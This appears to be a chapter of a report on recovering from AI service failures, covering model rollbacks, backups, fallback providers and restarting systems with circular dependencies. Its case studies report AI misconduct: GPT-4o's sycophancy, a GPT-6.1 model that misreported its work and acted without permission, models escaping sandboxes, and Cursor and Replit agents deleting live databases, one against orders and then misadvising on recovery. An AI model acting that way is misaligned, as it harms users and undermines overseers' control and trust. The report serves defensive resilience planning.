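Firms can also prepare a safe state for each task to fall back on. The retailer could hold refund requests in a queue for staff, and the hospital could keep the original records available without the model. Many databases can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, so a sudden stop doesn't leave the group half done. Letting the agent clean up before it is stopped would be risky if its own actions caused the problem.

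Staff also have to decide whether to stop an agent at once or check first. Let p be the probability that the agent is at fault, H the harm a faulty agent would do during the check, and C the cost of stopping it. Stopping at once costs C. Checking first costs p(H + C) on average, if staff stop the agent only when the check confirms the fault. Stopping at once is therefore better when:

pH > (1 − p)C

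Suppose there is a 20% chance that the retailer's refunds are wrong, and a check would take 15 minutes. At $800 a minute, H is $12,000 and pH is $2,400. If suspending refunds costs $1,000, the right-hand side is $800, so staff should suspend them immediately. If the only way to stop the refunds were to disable everything the retailer runs on P, at a cost of $5,000, the right-hand side would be $4,000 and staff should check first. A hospital can't easily put a dollar value on its patients' safety, but its staff face the same choice, and they will be slower to stop a faulty agent if doing so also switches off tools that patients need.

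## Rolling back a model, its configuration and its data

Suspending refunds stops the furniture retailer's losses, but customers still need a working assistant. A rollback is often the quickest way to provide one. Rolling back an AI model is harder than rolling back most software, because a model's behaviour depends on several parts that change at different times. A faulty model may also have written records that the older version will read.

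### What has to go back together

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are only one of the parts that determine what a user gets.

| Part | What it does | Risk if it doesn't match the restored version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned | The fault remains if it came from training |
| Serving software | Loads the weights and produces the answers | It may not run older weights, or may contain the fault itself |
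| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions with every request | Instructions written for the newer model may suit the older one badly |
| Tool permissions | Decide what the model can do | The older model may get powers that nobody tested it with |
| Routing | Decides which version answers each request | Some requests still reach the faulty version |
| Safety filters | Block or redirect dangerous requests | They may block too much or too little |
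| Records | Hold notes, memories and transactions that the model wrote | The older version reads the faulty one's mistakes and repeats them |

Two of Anthropic's models show why a rollback has to restore more than a model's weights. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Fable, the version for the general public, has stricter filters. When they block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. An engineer who restored Fable's weights without its filters would in effect be offering Mythos to everyone. The older models also have to be running to answer the requests that the filters block.

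A firm can record the exact versions of the model, configuration and data used in each release. Restoring all three together avoids mismatches, but it also undoes any good changes made since that release.

### The steps of a rollback

To roll back, responders choose an earlier version, fetch it, test it, load it onto servers and send users' requests to it. Any of these steps can have the same fault the responders are trying to repair.

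The old version is stored in a registry of past releases, which may have a circular dependency, as Atlassian's did. A registry can also supply the wrong version. If a firm automatically labels each release "stable" after a week without alarms, a release with a fault that takes two weeks to notice will still get that label. Responders should request a specific dated version and check its hash before trusting it.

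A deployment tool then puts the version on the servers. It depends on less if the registry holds a finished build, because rebuilding the software from source code also requires the build pipeline and every outside package the software uses. Another weakness of the retailer's tool is that it calls P to choose the version.

Tests that missed the fault in the new version can't show that the old one is better. The old version may even fail them if staff have since rewritten them to match the new behaviour. Testing the old version is still worthwhile, because it may not work with whatever has changed around it. Cloudflare tested its earlier file before sending it out in November 2025, even though much of its network was failing.

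Large models also take time to load, and a server usually can't answer users while it is loading one. Suppose a provider has 100 servers and needs 90 of them at its busiest time, so it can reload only ten at once. If each batch takes 30 minutes, the rollback takes five hours. At night, when the provider needs only 60, it can reload 40 at once and finish in an hour and a half. A provider with no spare servers must either roll back more slowly or turn some users away.

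### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused sycophantic behaviour in GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together probably weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

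The update generally did well in OpenAI's tests on stored questions. A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

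OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that free users already had the old version and that paying users would get it later that day.

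The prompt change is the most useful part of this case for other firms. No servers had to reload, so users got some relief a day or more before the rollback finished. But the change didn't repair the weights, and it would have been a poor permanent fix because a prompt can only partly counteract what a model learned in training.

The tests would also have been a poor basis for deciding on the rollback. If OpenAI had let a version go live only when users preferred it to the current one, that rule might have kept the sycophantic version in place. People had already used the old version widely without the same problem, which was better evidence in its favor.

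OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but was not always honest about what it had done and continued with tasks without asking permission. Holding back a model like this delays improvements by some months, but nobody has to reload servers or correct customers' records.

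### Claude Code's faults in spring 2026

In an account published on 23 April 2026, Anthropic traced the decline in Claude Code's quality during March and April to three changes in the software and instructions around the model, so reloading old weights would not have helped.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Duration | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
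| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The overlapping dates would have made a simple rollback unreliable. An engineer who restored the previous week's version on 1 April would have removed the bug but kept the lower default. Restoring a version old enough to remove both would have discarded nearly a month of other improvements. Anthropic instead dealt with each change separately once it knew what each one did.

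Changing models would not have helped either. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on the same day as the instruction to write less, so a user who noticed worse code could reasonably have blamed the new model and gone back to Opus 4.6. But Claude Code gave both models the instruction, and both scored 3% lower with it in Anthropic's later tests.

The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, as well as tests of individual parts and of the whole product. Anthropic later reran its AI code reviewer on the same changes, with enough of the surrounding code to understand them. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 didn't. A firm that switches everything back to an older model during an incident may therefore weaken the reviewer it needs to find the fault. It could keep the newer model for reviews while customers use the older one.

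Reversing a change can also bring back the problem it solved. Anthropic had lowered the default because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. The reversal was right, because users told the company they would rather have better answers and choose less reasoning for simple tasks. But some of them presumably had to wait longer again.

Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and removes lines one at a time to see what each does. It also restricts instructions meant for one model to that model. These measures should make later rollbacks easier, because engineers will know which line to remove. But they don't show whether a repair is complete. After Anthropic had announced that all three problems were over, one user quoted by Fortune still found Claude Code barely usable. The cause could have been an undiscovered fault or just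 a run of bad answers.

### How far back the clean versions go

A rollback needs a version from before the fault. Firms usually delete old versions on a schedule, so a clean version survives only if the firm keeps versions for longer than it takes to notice the fault. Suppose a fault enters the retailer's assistant on day 0, staff notice it on day 40, and the registry keeps 30 days of versions. The oldest version dates from day 10 and already contains the fault. More frequent copies wouldn't help, because every copy from those 30 days would contain it too.

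Claude Code's lower default lasted 34 days, so a firm that kept copies of its settings for 30 days would have had no copy of the old value by the end. An engineer could have typed that value back in, but nobody can retype a model's weights or a damaged database.

Keeping only some backups for longer costs less than keeping all of them for longer. Railway, the cloud host that PocketOS used, offers daily backups that it keeps for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. With all three, the retailer would still have a clean monthly copy on day 40. But that copy would be 40 to 70 days old, and restoring it over the live database would erase every legitimate order placed since it was made. Some services cover a much shorter period. Customers on the Core plan of Replit, a platform for building software with AI, can return a live database to any point in the previous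 seven days, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

Prompts and settings are small text files, so the retailer can keep every version indefinitely. Weights are larger, but a trillion of them at two bytes each take up only two terabytes, which is cheap to store compared with the cost of running the model. A provider should also keep the serving software that goes with each old model. The retailer can't store P's weights, so it can go back to an older model only for as long as P offers one.

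### Correcting the records

The retailer's records need different treatment from its model because good and bad entries are mixed together. The safest method is usually to restore the old copy on a separate system, compare it with the live database and correct only the damaged entries. To correct a wrong refund, staff would add a new entry to the ledger instead of deleting the original, so the accounts still show what happened. Some effects, such as an email telling a customer that the refund is coming, can't be undone.

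Finding the entries a faulty version of the assistant wrote is much easier if every entry records which version wrote it. Suppose the customer database contains 400,000 notes and the faulty version wrote 1,000 a day for 40 days. With version labels, staff have to check only those 40,000 notes instead of possibly all 400,000.

Engineers rolling back a model also need to check its memory. If a faulty version of the model behind Anthropic's CI/CD agent had added wrong lessons to the agent's memory file, an older version would read them too, and the fault would appear to survive the rollback. Engineers could then waste hours looking for a problem in the weights.

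### Backups that disappear with the original

When an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database, the company could no longer see its backups either. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, the day before Crane of PocketOS described it online. The agent, which ran in the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment. It deleted the database in about nine seconds, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

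Crane wrote, in a post copied on Readwise, that the newest remaining backup was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the agent's command had triggered further deletions that hid the more recent backups. Railway has since begun to delay the deletion of backups as well as data. That suggests the command affected the backups in some way, even though Railway could still recover their contents.

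PocketOS recovered its data from offsite copies that Railway calls disaster backups. Railway makes these whether or not a customer has set up any backups, and the agent hadn't reached them even with its account-wide token. Tom's Hardware reported that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

Other customers couldn't count on the same recovery. Eleven days before PocketOS's loss, a customer's volume disappeared after the same kind of command. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee answered that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Another customer later wiped part of a database with a command run inside the database, and asked for the same help PocketOS had received. Someone replied in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that the two situations were very different, since Railway's snapshot protects against the loss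 of a whole volume. A destructive command from a customer's own program looks like ordinary use to the host.

People often mention the Replit deletion of July 2025 alongside the PocketOS one, but in Replit's case the means of recovery survived. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no changes. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work.

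The agent's advice against a rollback was wrong, and Lemkin got the data back. Nolan describes a manual recovery, while the engineer Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ran the rollback despite the advice. According to The Stack, Replit's own documentation stated that a rollback covered database changes. The agent that caused the damage was also advising Lemkin on how to repair it, and its mistake could have made a recoverable loss permanent. Lemkin said afterwards that it would have been better to challenge the agent's answer. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback system.

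A third owner, Grigorev, also recovered lost data, with help from Amazon's support staff. Fortune (2026) reports that a coding agent had erased Grigorev's live website, including years of course data, after a set-up mistake on a new laptop caused it to misidentify which systems were real. Three well-known cases are weak evidence of how often such recoveries succeed, and two of these needed the hosting company's help. The retailer should keep at least one copy in an account that neither its assistant nor its everyday engineering credentials can alter. Railway's documentation similarly recommends that customers also make exports that they control.

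### The European rule for banks

Article 12 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms that restore backup data using their own systems to use ones that are "physically and logically segregated from the source ICT [information and communication technology] system". They must also protect these systems from unauthorised access and corruption, test their restoration procedures periodically, and check the integrity of their data after an incident.

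Article 12 doesn't define "own systems" or "source ICT system". The EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, answered a question about them in *DORA038*. It interprets "own systems" as systems over which the firm has full control and responsibility, and segregation as having no direct connection to the main system. A bank that restores its data on a rented cloud may not have full control of that cloud.

The rule covers where a firm restores its data, which isn't quite the problem PocketOS had. A firm could set up a separate restoration system and still allow both the database and the backups to be deleted with one token. The requirement to protect data from unauthorised access should discourage this, but Article 12 has no specific rule on an AI agent's credentials.

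The tests that DORA requires might catch the mistake. Article 11 requires most financial firms to test their recovery plans at least once a year and after any substantive change to systems that support critical functions. All but the smallest of these firms must include switching between their main and backup systems in the tests. Some small institutions follow simpler rules. The furniture retailer isn't a financial firm, so it has no such duty, but an annual test restoration on a separate machine would be cheap for a business of its size.

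### When to repair forward

Repairing forward means fixing the current version instead of rolling back to an earlier one. It is often better when the earlier version has a known security flaw, because a rollback reopens the flaw and attackers may already know how to use it. A firm can prevent such rollbacks by giving each release a security number and setting the deployment tool to reject any release below a minimum. The firm has to raise the minimum soon after each security fix, but raising it too soon will block a rollback if the fix turns out to be faulty.

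Rolling back an AI model may bring back flaws in how the old version behaves. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the new model less likely, in controlled tests, to break out of a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A firm that went back to an earlier Mythos model because of a fault in 5.2's answers would probably be using an agent more likely to escape, so it would need to tighten permissions and strengthen the sandbox first.

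Old software may also be unable to read new data. If an update has changed how the retailer's database stores refunds, the earlier version may crash or misread the amounts. Engineers can avoid this by adding the new format while keeping the old one, and removing the old one only when they no longer expect to roll back.

The choice also depends on how long a repair will take. Suppose the current fault costs the firm N dollars an hour and the old version's weaknesses would cost O dollars an hour. A rollback takes R hours and costs K dollars in staff time and lost improvements, while a proper fix takes F hours whether or not the firm rolls back first. Rolling back is then cheaper when:

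(N − O) × (F − R) > K

If N is $500, O is $100, F is 24 hours and R is two hours, a rollback saves $8,800, well above a K of $3,000. If engineers could fix the current version in five hours, the saving would be only $1,200, which is less than K, so repairing forward would be better. When O is greater than N, as it may be when the old version has a serious security flaw, rolling back never saves money. Engineers tend to underestimate how long a fix will take, so a close result that favours repairing forward is suspect.

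A firm that can do neither safely may have to switch the model off. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and later restored it under new security commitments. The model was offline for roughly three weeks, and customers who had built products on it had to use another model or do without one.

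## Switching to another model or provider

Customers who lost Claude Fable 5 had some time to look for a replacement. In an ordinary outage, the furniture retailer may have only minutes before its customers give up, so its engineers have to connect and test a fallback in advance.

### How a switch works

Suppose the retailer signs up with a second provider, Q. The retailer's assistant then sends every request to a routing program, which forwards it to P or Q. The program uses what engineers call a circuit breaker. It counts how many of P's recent replies failed or came late. When the count passes a threshold, it sends requests to Q and occasionally tries P to see whether P has recovered.

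It is hard to choose the failure rate at which to switch providers. At the peak of OpenAI's outage in June 2025, about a quarter of requests from programs failed. A routing program that switched only when half of them failed would have stayed with OpenAI throughout. A threshold of 5% would have triggered a switch, but it would also trigger one during brief faults that a retry could get past. Neither threshold detects a decline in output quality, so a person has to decide when to switch for that reason.

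Providers use different formats for instructions, tool descriptions and results. Suppose a retailer uses provider P and keeps provider Q as a backup. Software can convert the formats, but it can't make Q's model behave like P's. P's model might issue a refund only after the customer gives an order number, while Q's might go ahead with a guess based on the conversation. The retailer therefore needs separate instructions for Q and has to update both sets whenever its refund policy changes.

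Switching in the middle of a task is risky. P may fail just after the assistant has issued a refund but before the conversation shows it. Q's model would then read the conversation and issue the refund again. The refund system can prevent this by rejecting a second refund for the same item, whichever model requests it.

In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) suggests testing a fallback by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow. Staff should be able to finish the same task without requesting new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers.

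Requests should return to P gradually. If the routing program sends everything back after one successful request, it may switch back and forth every few minutes. It could instead send 5% of requests to P for 15 minutes, then send the rest if few of those fail.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

A second provider is much less useful if it fails at the same time as the first. On the morning of 3 September 2026 in the US, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all had outages. (Grok is the model of SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX.)

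| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 13:25 | Anthropic reports errors in several Claude models |
| 13:30 | SpaceXAI reports that Grok is down |
| 13:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 14:43 | A routing error begins at OpenAI |
| 15:17 | OpenAI applies a fix |
| 15:25 | Anthropic says only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still have errors |
| 16:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
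| 17:05 | SpaceXAI marks Grok's outage as resolved |

Ticong calculated that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes. If OpenAI's outage ended with its fix at 15:17, the overlap was only 34 minutes. But Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) mentions a later period of errors at OpenAI, so a customer who switched back right after the fix might have had to switch again.

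SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis compute centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", without naming them. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that Musk promised corrective action, but the company didn't explain what had gone wrong. OpenAI told WIRED that a routing error had made ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, unavailable for some users. Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue and gave no further details. No company has confirmed a common cause.

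The Memphis outage could explain Claude's errors as well as Grok's, since they began within minutes of each other. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). A SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026) shows that the deal also covers capacity at a second site, Colossus II. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that Claude users received "overloaded" errors, which could result from a sudden loss of servers, a surge in demand or a fault in Anthropic's own software.

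SpaceXAI didn't say which Memphis building had failed. A fault confined to Colossus 1 probably wouldn't have stopped Grok if Anthropic was still using all of that building. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres before renting it out, so the sites may run fairly separately. A fault at Colossus II could have affected both companies.

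OpenAI's trouble started more than an hour later. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* mentions speculation by X users that people had moved to ChatGPT when Claude and Grok failed. The timing is some evidence that this didn't cause OpenAI's trouble, because OpenAI applied its fix while Grok and some Claude models were still down and displaced users would still have been arriving. But the extra traffic could have exposed a routing fault that engineers then repaired.

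Other people blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no matching incident in Azure's published history, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no report of a major failure at Azure, AWS or Cloudflare. A smaller fault might not have appeared on a public status page.

Part of the overlap could also be chance. Notebookcheck counted 55 incidents on OpenAI's status page in July and August. If they began at random times, an OpenAI incident would have started during about one in ten outages as long as Claude's. Most of those incidents were probably smaller than the one on 3 September, so a coincidence of this size would be rarer. But large disruptions have become much more common. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that the number of days on which a major AI app drew over ten times its usual number of complaints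 rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later. PulseAugur's *AI outages highlight need for multi-provider gateway architecture* summarises a developer's post that describes another overlap in outages of the same three services, on 2 June 2026.

Firms shouldn't estimate joint downtime by multiplying two providers' failure rates. By Notebookcheck's figures, ChatGPT was unavailable for about 467 minutes in 90 days and Claude's website for about 778. If those outages were independent, both would be down together for less than three minutes on average over that period. They overlapped for at least 34 minutes on 3 September alone. A single coincidence can exceed such a small average, so the overlap doesn't prove a shared cause, but a three-minute estimate would have been a poor basis for planning.

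The morning was probably worse for people using chat apps than for firms with a working fallback. OpenAI's incident record listed parts of ChatGPT and Codex, and Notebookcheck doesn't mention any effect on OpenAI's API. A retailer that switched its assistant from Claude to that API may have had no trouble. Sonnet 5 wasn't on Anthropic's list of affected models, although it had errors before the main outage and briefly near the end. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google didn't confirm an outage.

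### What rival providers share

Customers can rarely see which suppliers two model providers share, though financial filings and outage reports reveal some of them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a prospectus in which Anthropic says it rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. All four also develop AI models.

| Layer | Example of sharing | How it could affect two providers |
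|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Anthropic and OpenAI both use Microsoft's | A regional failure removes servers from both |
| Leased data centre | Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceXAI in Memphis | A power or network fault stops both tenants' machines |
| Chips | Many providers use Nvidia's | A faulty driver update causes errors at each firm that installs it |
| Content network | Cloudflare carries traffic for ChatGPT and Claude | Users can't reach models that are still running |
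| Login service | Employees use one company account for several AI tools | Staff can't open either tool |

Two providers that share a supplier won't always fail together. Anthropic, for example, has software that distributes work across its clouds and across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If one supplier fails, the software may be able to move the work to the others, provided they have spare capacity. But a fault in the software itself could affect every cloud at once.

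A supplier can also withdraw capacity from Anthropic for business reasons, and Anthropic's customers have no say in the decision. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers might put their own computing needs first. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice, though *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that initial periods ending in January and March 2027 must pass first. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes Musk reserving the right to reclaim the capacity if Anthropic's AI harms humanity.

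### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Google's outage in June 2025 is a well-documented example of a hidden link between two infrastructure companies. Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check that each request is authorized and within the customer's quota. In late May, engineers added a new quota check that couldn't handle blank values. Nothing triggered the faulty code until 12 June, when a policy change containing blank fields entered the database. The database copied the change around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

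Google's engineers turned off the new check everywhere within about 40 minutes. Most regions then recovered, but a large one in Iowa took up to about two hours and 40 minutes because the restarting programs overloaded the database they all read.

Workers KV, the Cloudflare data store that also failed in November 2025, kept its master copy of the data partly with an outside cloud company, which Cloudflare told reporters was Google. A customer might reasonably have chosen Cloudflare as protection against a Google failure, since Cloudflare runs its own global network, and still have depended on Google. About 90% of requests to Workers KV failed during an outage of nearly two and a half hours, though frequently used data that Cloudflare had stored closer to users remained available.

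Workers AI, which runs models on Cloudflare's network, relied on Workers KV to route requests, and all requests to Workers AI failed. A firm that tried to switch from a model on Google Cloud to one on Workers AI that day could have lost both. The two services' contracts, addresses and status pages would not have shown the connection.

### Choosing a fallback

The retailer has at least five options. The table gives rough judgements, and the switching times assume that staff have already tested the fallback.

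| Fallback | What it can survive | Quality | Cost of readiness | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model on another cloud | Faults in P's own servers or in one cloud | Almost the same | Low | Seconds to minutes |
| Another provider's model | Faults in P's servers or model | Similar, with its own prompts | Moderate | Seconds to minutes |
| Open-weight model on the retailer's machines | Outages at any model provider | Usually lower | High | Minutes |
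| Simple rules | Failure of every model | Good for a few expected requests | Low | Seconds |
| Manual work | Most software failures, if staff can reach the records | Good but slow | Depends on spare staff | Minutes to hours |

Running the same model on another cloud needs the fewest changes, and Anthropic's 2025 routing bug suggests that it can help. The bug was much rarer on Amazon's Bedrock, so a customer who had moved there would have avoided nearly all the misrouting. Moving wouldn't help if the fault were in the model's weights, or if the developer withdrew the model everywhere, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

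A different provider's model protects against both of those problems, but it may still make some of the same mistakes because models' errors are correlated.

Notebookcheck recommends running a model on the user's own hardware when a provider is unreachable, but acknowledges that it won't match the best hosted models. A business would have to pay for both the hardware and the staff time to install security updates, test new versions and make sure that the machines can handle the whole workload. The retailer could reduce that cost by using the local model only for simple questions.

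Rules can handle some requests without any model. A web form that asks for an order number and displays the delivery date could replace many of the assistant's conversations. A customer with an unusual complaint would still need a person.

Staff can't take over every conversation, though. The assistant handles 10,000 a day, an average of about 417 an hour. If one employee can handle ten an hour, the retailer would need 42 people on duty at all times. If only 5% of conversations are urgent, three people could keep up with those while the rest waited. The retailer should decide beforehand which conversations count as urgent, because P's model won't be available to sort them.

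### When many customers switch at once

A fallback that works for one customer may fail if thousands use it at once. Suppose three providers of equal size each run at 80% of capacity. If one fails and half its traffic moves evenly to the other two, both will be full. If two fail, the third will be full once it receives one in eight of the displaced requests. Automatic switching makes this worse, since routing programs with similar thresholds may all move their traffic within the same minute.

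On 3 September, users displaced from Claude and Grok would have increased OpenAI's load by a relatively small proportion, because ChatGPT has far more users than either. If ChatGPT had failed first, its users would have been more likely to overload a smaller provider. A company can have the same problem when users of its newest model all move to an older one that runs on fewer servers.

Providers limit how many requests each customer can send. If the retailer needs 60 requests a minute at busy times but its little-used account with Q allows 20, two-thirds of its requests will fail even if Q is working normally. The retailer could ask for a higher limit in advance, but that doesn't guarantee Q will have enough capacity. Some providers sell reserved capacity, which is safer but costs money even when it's unused.

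The retailer can also reduce its own demand. Its routing program could send urgent requests first, queue the others and wait a little longer before each retry. A random delay would keep many customers from retrying at the same moment.

### What financial regulators require

Financial regulators worry that many banks use the same few technology companies. Article 28 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. The strategies must account for a provider failing or its service getting worse, which could include a model giving worse answers. Firms must identify alternatives, plan how to move their data and services, and test and review the plans.

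Article 29 requires firms to consider, before signing a contract for such a service, whether they could easily replace the provider and whether they already rely heavily on it or on closely connected companies. Firms must also consider the risks from long chains of subcontractors. A careful bank would ask a model provider which clouds and data centres it uses, although the answer might be out of date within months.

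DORA also lets EU supervisors directly oversee technology companies that they designate as critical to the financial system. The first list named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Cloudflare. The supervisors published it on 18 November 2025, the day of Cloudflare's global outage.

The UK's financial regulators have had similar rules since January 2025 for third parties that the Treasury designates as critical. Britain's banking regulator also expects banks to plan for both emergency and orderly exits from important suppliers.

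An exit plan doesn't necessarily give a firm a fallback that works within minutes. A bank could have satisfied its supervisor with a tested plan to replace its model provider over three months and still had no working assistant on 3 September. DORA allows firms to use several suppliers but doesn't require them to. That makes sense, because a second supplier can introduce its own faults.

### Whether two providers are better than one

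An engineer could reasonably object that two poorly maintained provider integrations are less reliable than one well-maintained integration. The retailer has to maintain every prompt, tool and permission for both providers, and the routing program can fail even when both providers are working.

Cloudflare's experience shows both the difficulty of maintaining a second provider and the risk of going without one. Before the June 2025 outage, it had stopped using a second storage company for Workers KV while it redesigned the system, partly because keeping the two copies in sync had caused inconsistent data. This left Workers KV with no protection when Google failed.

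As with a recovery tool, the benefit of a fallback provider depends on how often it works when the primary provider has failed. Notebookcheck reports 99.5% uptime over 90 days for Anthropic's API, or about 648 minutes of downtime. A fallback that works for 70% of that time would prevent about 454 minutes of downtime. One that nobody maintains might work for only 20% of it and prevent about 130 minutes. A single bad update to the routing program that stopped the assistant for 150 minutes would cause more downtime than the unmaintained fallback prevented.

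The retailer could keep Q working by sending it 5% of ordinary conversations every day. Expired credentials, outdated prompts and broken tools would then show up while P was still available. Some customers would get slightly different answers, and engineers would have to monitor two models. If the retailer can't spare anyone for that work, it would probably do better to stay with P, set up the order form and train a few employees to handle urgent refunds.

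## Restarting when every service needs another first

While the furniture retailer relies on its fallback, engineers at P still have to restart the failed services. A single stopped service can usually start by using the others that are still running. In a cold start, such as after a region-wide power failure, no services are running, and some may be unable to start without each other.

### Finding a starting order

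Engineers can draw the services as a directed graph, with an arrow from each service to everything it needs before it can start. They can then use topological sorting to find a starting order. They pick a service that needs nothing, put it first, and erase every arrow that points to it. Then they pick another service with no outgoing arrows, put it next, and repeat until no such service remains.

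If every remaining service needs another remaining service, the dependency graph contains a cycle. A path that starts at any of these services and keeps moving to one that the current service needs must eventually return to a service it has already passed, because the number of services is finite. No starting order works for the services in a cycle, because each would have to start before itself.

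Suppose P has these five services:

| Service | What it needs before it can start |
|---|---|
| Login | The secrets store, for the key that signs login tokens |
| Secrets store, which holds keys and passwords | The deployment tool, which puts it on a server |
| Deployment tool | Login, to check who is giving the command |
| Model server | The deployment tool and the secrets store |
| Incident-response agent | The model server and login |

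The sort fails immediately because each of the five services needs another to start first. Login needs the secrets store, which needs the deployment tool, which needs login. The model server and the agent aren't part of this cycle, but they can't start until someone breaks it.

P can break the cycle by keeping an emergency credential on the deployment tool's own disk, so the tool can accept a command without contacting login. The restart order is then deployment tool, secrets store, login, model server, agent. The credential needs permission only to start the secrets store. Once login is running, engineers can use the deployment tool normally.

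Storing a copy of the signing key on the login server would also break the cycle, but the restricted credential is safer because anyone who stole the key could impersonate every employee.

The agent comes last in any valid order, so P's engineers need to be able to do the other four steps without it.

### Meta's scheduler

Meta has a larger version of this problem. Its scheduler, Twine, manages the programs in each region, including the ones that make up Twine itself. After a power failure, millions of services have to start and find each other, but none can start until Twine does.

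Meta's *Lights out systems on validating instant power loss readiness* (2026) describes safeguards against circular dependencies in Twine. Engineers identified which of Twine's parts need each other at startup, and automated tests check for new circular dependencies before each release. If one gets through, a recovery kit can start Twine's parts without Twine.

One circular dependency did get through, in the incident where Meta's scheduler stopped the database that held the scheduler's own records. A separate, higher-level scheduler should have managed that database, but according to Lopreiato and colleagues, the database had ended up under the scheduler that depended on it. Engineers later moved it up a level. A talk notice from @Scale, Meta's engineering conference series, dates what appears to be the same incident to March 2025. Meta now says it has solved the problem of circular dependencies,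 but the incident suggests that it should keep the kit.

Shutting down in the right order can be just as difficult. Meta sends programs a warning signal when a region loses power, so that they can stop cleanly. The signal also shut down the parts of Twine that were managing the shutdown, and some programs never received the signal. Meta considered keeping a list of programs that shouldn't get it, but instead let Twine's parts ignore it, which was simpler.

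Recovery continues after every program has started. In the full order that @Scale (2023) gives for a Meta region, the control plane comes back first, followed by the data services. The region then fills its caches and catches up on missed data before users' traffic returns. Meta has since tested this recovery by cutting power to large production regions, although the tests have mostly covered storage and databases, not regions serving live users.

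### Why a system can stay down after the cause has gone

A correct starting order doesn't help if the services crash again as soon as users return. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named this kind of failure metastable. A trigger puts the system into "a bad state that persists even when the trigger is removed" (quoted in Brooker, 2021, *Metastability and Distributed Systems*). This happens in systems that can't control how much work arrives. Something about the bad state, such as retries, keeps the load above what the system can handle.

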